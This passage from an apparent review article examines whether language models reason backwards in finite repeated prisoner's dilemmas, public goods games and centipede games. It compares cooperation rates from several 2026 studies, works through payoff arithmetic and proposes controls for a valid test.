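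| Model | Sequences | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 63% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 90% | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2% | 1% | 1% |

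Affonso reports that Anthropic's frontier models cooperate in 57% of final rounds. This is about right for three of the four, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in only 32%. The change from round 9 to round 10 is more informative than the level, because the level depends on the opponents. Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation didn't fall at the end. All the models in the table except GPT-5 Nano played only against fixed programs, including tit-for-tat, constant defection and random choice. Over all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent had defected, so the programs' defections account for much of the gap between 57% and 100%.

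Affonso suggests that these models value cooperation for its own sake and notes that fairness and mutual benefit appear in their written reasoning even in the last round. Affonso also accepts that the models may not be inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation.

Simple generosity explains these results poorly. Suppose a model values each of its opponent's points at a fraction *w* of its own. In the last round of a standard prisoner's dilemma, it should cooperate with an opponent it expects to cooperate if 3 + 3*w* > 5, or *w* > 2/3. It should cooperate with an opponent it expects to defect if 5*w* > 1 + *w*, or *w* > 1/4. A generous model would therefore be more willing to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator, but Claude Opus 4.6 was much less willing. A preference for treating others as they have treated it fits the results better, though some of the model's retaliation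 in earlier rounds could have been an attempt to bring the opponent back to cooperation.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in rounds 8 and 9 and never in round 10. Affonso compares this with the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which each player cooperates until near the end to keep the other's trust. Gemini's written reasoning also changed in round 10, from words such as "trust" and "reputation" to words such as "strategic" and "defect".

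These figures show no sign that the expected defection in round 10 affected round 9. That could still be consistent with sound backward reasoning, because defecting only in round 10 earns 32 against tit-for-tat, while starting in round 9 earns 30. An agent that knew it faced tit-for-tat and reasoned backwards perfectly would therefore wait until the last round. Gemini 3 Pro knew only that it faced "another player", so it may have judged that a tit-for-tat opponent was likely, or it may never have reasoned back from round 10 to round 9.

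GPT-5 Nano came closest to the backward-induction solution, defecting at least 97% of the time in every round. But a model that treated each round as a separate game would do the same. All of Affonso's games had a known end, so the results can't show whether the end affected GPT-5 Nano's choices. Testing that would require the comparison that Pal and colleagues made.

The percentages also combine ten games. Four are prisoner's dilemmas and three are public goods games, and in all seven a selfish player should contribute nothing in the last round. But another is a shared-resource game in which everyone gets nothing if the players take too much, so a selfish player has reason to show some restraint even in the last round. The frontier models played each opponent only once in each game, so the estimates for individual models are imprecise.

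### Smaller models in a public goods game

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) studied one family of models, Qwen 2.5, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the main game, four players each received 20 tokens per round for ten rounds and chose how many to put into a common pot. Each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gained a net 0.6 but the contributor lost 0.6.

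In the human data, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. Teo then told models explicitly which round was the last. Even the largest model kept contributing as before at every temperature setting but one, and Teo treats that exception as noise.

The largest instruction-tuned model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the prompt gave a chance of the game continuing than when it gave a fixed end. The model also adjusted its contribution in response to what others gave, about as strongly as people do. Teo concludes that the models recall a typical level of play for a category of game and don't work out what to do from the current round.

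A general preference for helping the group could explain why contributions stayed flat, but not why a fixed end lowered them in every round. A learned association between finite games and lower cooperation explains both. The result is still a limited test of backward induction. The models kept contributing in the last round, where contributing nothing requires no prediction about anyone, so they failed before backward reasoning could begin. Qwen 2.5 is also much weaker than current models, and Teo notes that Affonso's larger models did defect at the end.

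### A six-move centipede game with two endings

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, tested eight models on a six-move centipede game. They asked for a choice at each position separately and described the earlier passes in the prompt. This method shows each model's whole strategy, including what it would do at positions it would never reach in its own play.

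The table shows the payoffs with Ann and Bob in the two roles. The last column shows how likely the opponent must be to pass next for passing to be better than taking now, assuming the player takes at their next turn.

| Move | Player | Ann, Bob if the player takes | Chance of a pass needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 30, 10 | 14% |
| 2 | Bob | 20, 60 | 33% |
| 3 | Ann | 90, 30 | 45% |
| 4 | Bob | 40, 120 | 54% |
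| 5 | Ann | 150, 50 | Never pays |
| 6 | Bob | 60, 180 | Never pays |

If Bob passes at move 6, both players get nothing in the "zero-end" version and an equal share in the "fair-end" version. That share is less than both the 180 Bob gets by taking at move 6 and the 150 Ann gets by taking at move 5. The backward induction solution is therefore to take at every move in both versions.

GPT-5.1 passed at every move of the fair-end game. Doubt about the opponent might justify its first four passes, but not the last two. Either it didn't treat the points as its goal or it failed to compare them. In the zero-end game, it wasn't likely to take until the second half. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took from move 3 onwards.

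GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B took almost every time at most positions, which looks like backward induction. But GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B had success rates below 23% on a test of whether they understood the game, while most of the other models scored above 97%. A model that can't answer questions about the rules probably hasn't solved the game, and may just favour the option that ends it.

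Saponara and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning and calculated each choice from the probabilities of the first word or symbol of the answer. The results therefore show what the models chose without working through the game, and a model allowed to reason might play differently.

The researchers also compared the models with people, 164 of whom had played the zero-end game and 162 the fair-end game. The prospect of a fair ending made people more cooperative but hardly affected most models. A backward reasoner should play the same way in both games because the ending doesn't change the solution, but a model meant to simulate people should become more cooperative, as they did.

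The researchers also described to each model how a human participant had divided points with someone else, and told the model to act on those preferences. More generous profiles generally made the models less likely to take, except at move 6 of the zero-end game, where a generous player has an extra reason to take because passing leaves both players with nothing. The models can evidently choose moves that suit the preferences they are given. But when they answered the same division questions on their own behalf, their answers didn't predict how they played the centipede game by default. This weakens the idea that stable generosity explains why they pass.

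### Imitation and reasoning about copies

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might pass because people pass. Saponara and colleagues used two prompts, one asking the model to choose as a participant and the other asking it to predict a participant's choice. The models' default play was much the same under both, as one would expect if they chose by predicting people. But they predicted people poorly. Their choices were far more uniform than people's, and in the zero-end game a coin toss at each move matched the human results better than six of the eight models did, even after the researchers had given the models human preferences.

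Models could also imitate what people write about games, which may differ from how people play. In the textbook solution to the centipede game, the first player takes immediately. A model that had memorised this solution would appear to reason backwards, while one that had learned general advice about trust might cooperate to the end.

Reasoning about copies may also lead models to cooperate. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy of themselves. Their cooperation therefore depended on the correlation rather than on shared identity, as evidential reasoning would predict.

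This explanation doesn't account for all cooperation at the end of a game. Affonso's frontier models faced fixed programs whose moves were not correlated with theirs in this way, although the models may not have known that. In the experiment by Pal and colleagues, GPT-5 defected in round 10 even against itself. As explained earlier, a correlation also gives the player who moves last in a centipede game no reason to pass.

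Za and colleagues also found that different model families responded in opposite ways to the same instructions about being rational. Researchers therefore can't assume that telling a model to "play rationally" will make it satisfy the premises of backward induction.

### When backward induction is the wrong yardstick

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) correct an earlier version of their paper. Seven models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which every game lasted 15 rounds. The prompts gave the number of the current round but no information about the game's end. The earlier version wrongly said that the models knew the maximum number of rounds, and it compared their cooperation with the constant defection that backward induction predicts.

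The models cooperated in 89% to 95% of valid responses, averaged over blocks of rounds, through round 15. They didn't know when the game would end, so backward induction didn't apply, and conditional cooperation could be an equilibrium for players who thought the game likely to continue. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore withdrew the comparison. If the models had known the end, their cooperation would have been a clear departure from backward induction.

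Their audit also found that a limit on response length caused some models to return empty answers, which the software silently replaced with fixed moves. This invalidated the results for one model, Kimi K2. In a test of the last round, such an error could make a missing answer look like generosity or calculation.

Other recent experiments deliberately leave the end uncertain. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) stops every game after at most ten periods, but its prompt says that the number is unknown. The prompt in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) gives a 70% chance of another round. These designs suit other questions, but they can't show whether models unravel a game with a known end.

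News reports can obscure the difference between knowing which round is last and knowing only the chance that the game will end. 404 Media's *Gemini is strict and punitive while ChatGPT is catastrophically cooperative researchers say* describes tournaments in which Gemini models became more willing to defect as the final round approached, while OpenAI's models took little account of the time left. According to The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints*, the models had only the probability that the game would end. Gemini's sensitivity to time is relevant to cooperation in general, but it isn't evidence of backward induction from a known last round.

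### What a valid test needs

A valid test has to tell the players when the game ends and check that they have understood, but it should not tell them how to solve the game. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs agents to use backward induction in finite games. If a model defects after reading that prompt, this shows that it can follow the instruction, but not that it would use backward induction without being told to.

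Researchers could distinguish between several of the rival explanations by asking the model about one position in the four-move game at a time, starting from the end. At each position they would record the model's choice and, as Wang did with people, its beliefs about the other player.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Bob passes at move 4 | He misjudges the payoffs, or cares about more than his own points |
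| Ann wrongly expects Bob to pass at move 4 | She fails to reason from his position, or doubts that he will choose well |
| Ann expects Bob to take at move 4, but passes at move 3 | She doesn't act on her forecast, or cares about his payoff |
| Ann passes at move 1 and thinks Bob is more than one third likely to pass next | She doubts that he will follow the backward-induction solution |
| Ann passes at move 1 but is sure that Bob will take next | She doesn't act on her forecast, or cares about his payoff |

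Researchers need to know the players' preferences to predict play by backward induction. If Bob values each of Ann's points at more than a third of one of his own, he prefers (6,5) to (3,6) and passes at move 4. If Ann knows this, backward induction predicts that both players will pass throughout. Two models that always passed might therefore have solved the game correctly for their preferences.

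Changing the payoffs would help distinguish calculation from memory. Under the contract described earlier, Bob's taking at move 4 pays (5,4) instead of (3,6), which reverses the solution at all four moves. A model that works backwards should then switch from taking to passing, while one that has merely learned to take in centipede games would keep taking. Race to 100 could separately test whether a model can reason backwards when trust and generosity have no role.

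To test whether Ann passes because she is unsure what Bob will do, researchers could tell her exactly which program he runs. If she stops passing once she knows that it takes at move 2, her earlier passes probably came from that uncertainty. For repeated games, researchers would also need a matched version with an open end, like the one that Pal and colleagues used, and opponents that can respond to the approaching end. Fixed programs such as tit-for-tat reward players for cooperating until the last round, so a good reasoner has no reason to defect earlier against them.

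The way researchers ask for moves may also affect play. Most centipede experiments with people let the players move in turn, but Wang asked for complete strategies. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) describes an experiment designed to test whether people play differently under the two methods. The method could matter for language models too, because a prompt that includes "you passed at move 1" might make a model more likely to pass again.

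A single game can't show whether models learn to unravel with experience, as people do. *SODE* (2026) proposes recording the round of first defection in each game and checking whether it moves earlier over a series of games. The agents in its design see only anonymous totals from previous games, so they can't carry a reputation with a particular partner from one game to the next.

Researchers also need to report the exact model and whether it could reason before answering. In three pairs of models that Affonso compared, the version with reasoning scored higher on strategic depth, a measure that includes centipede games, but the effect on cooperation differed between providers. No published experiment appears to combine all these controls. The newest models in the known-end experiments described here, such as Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, are no longer the strongest available,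 and cooperation has changed sharply from one generation to the next. Among the models Affonso tested, cooperation fell from 50% to 1.5% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8% to 57% between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash.
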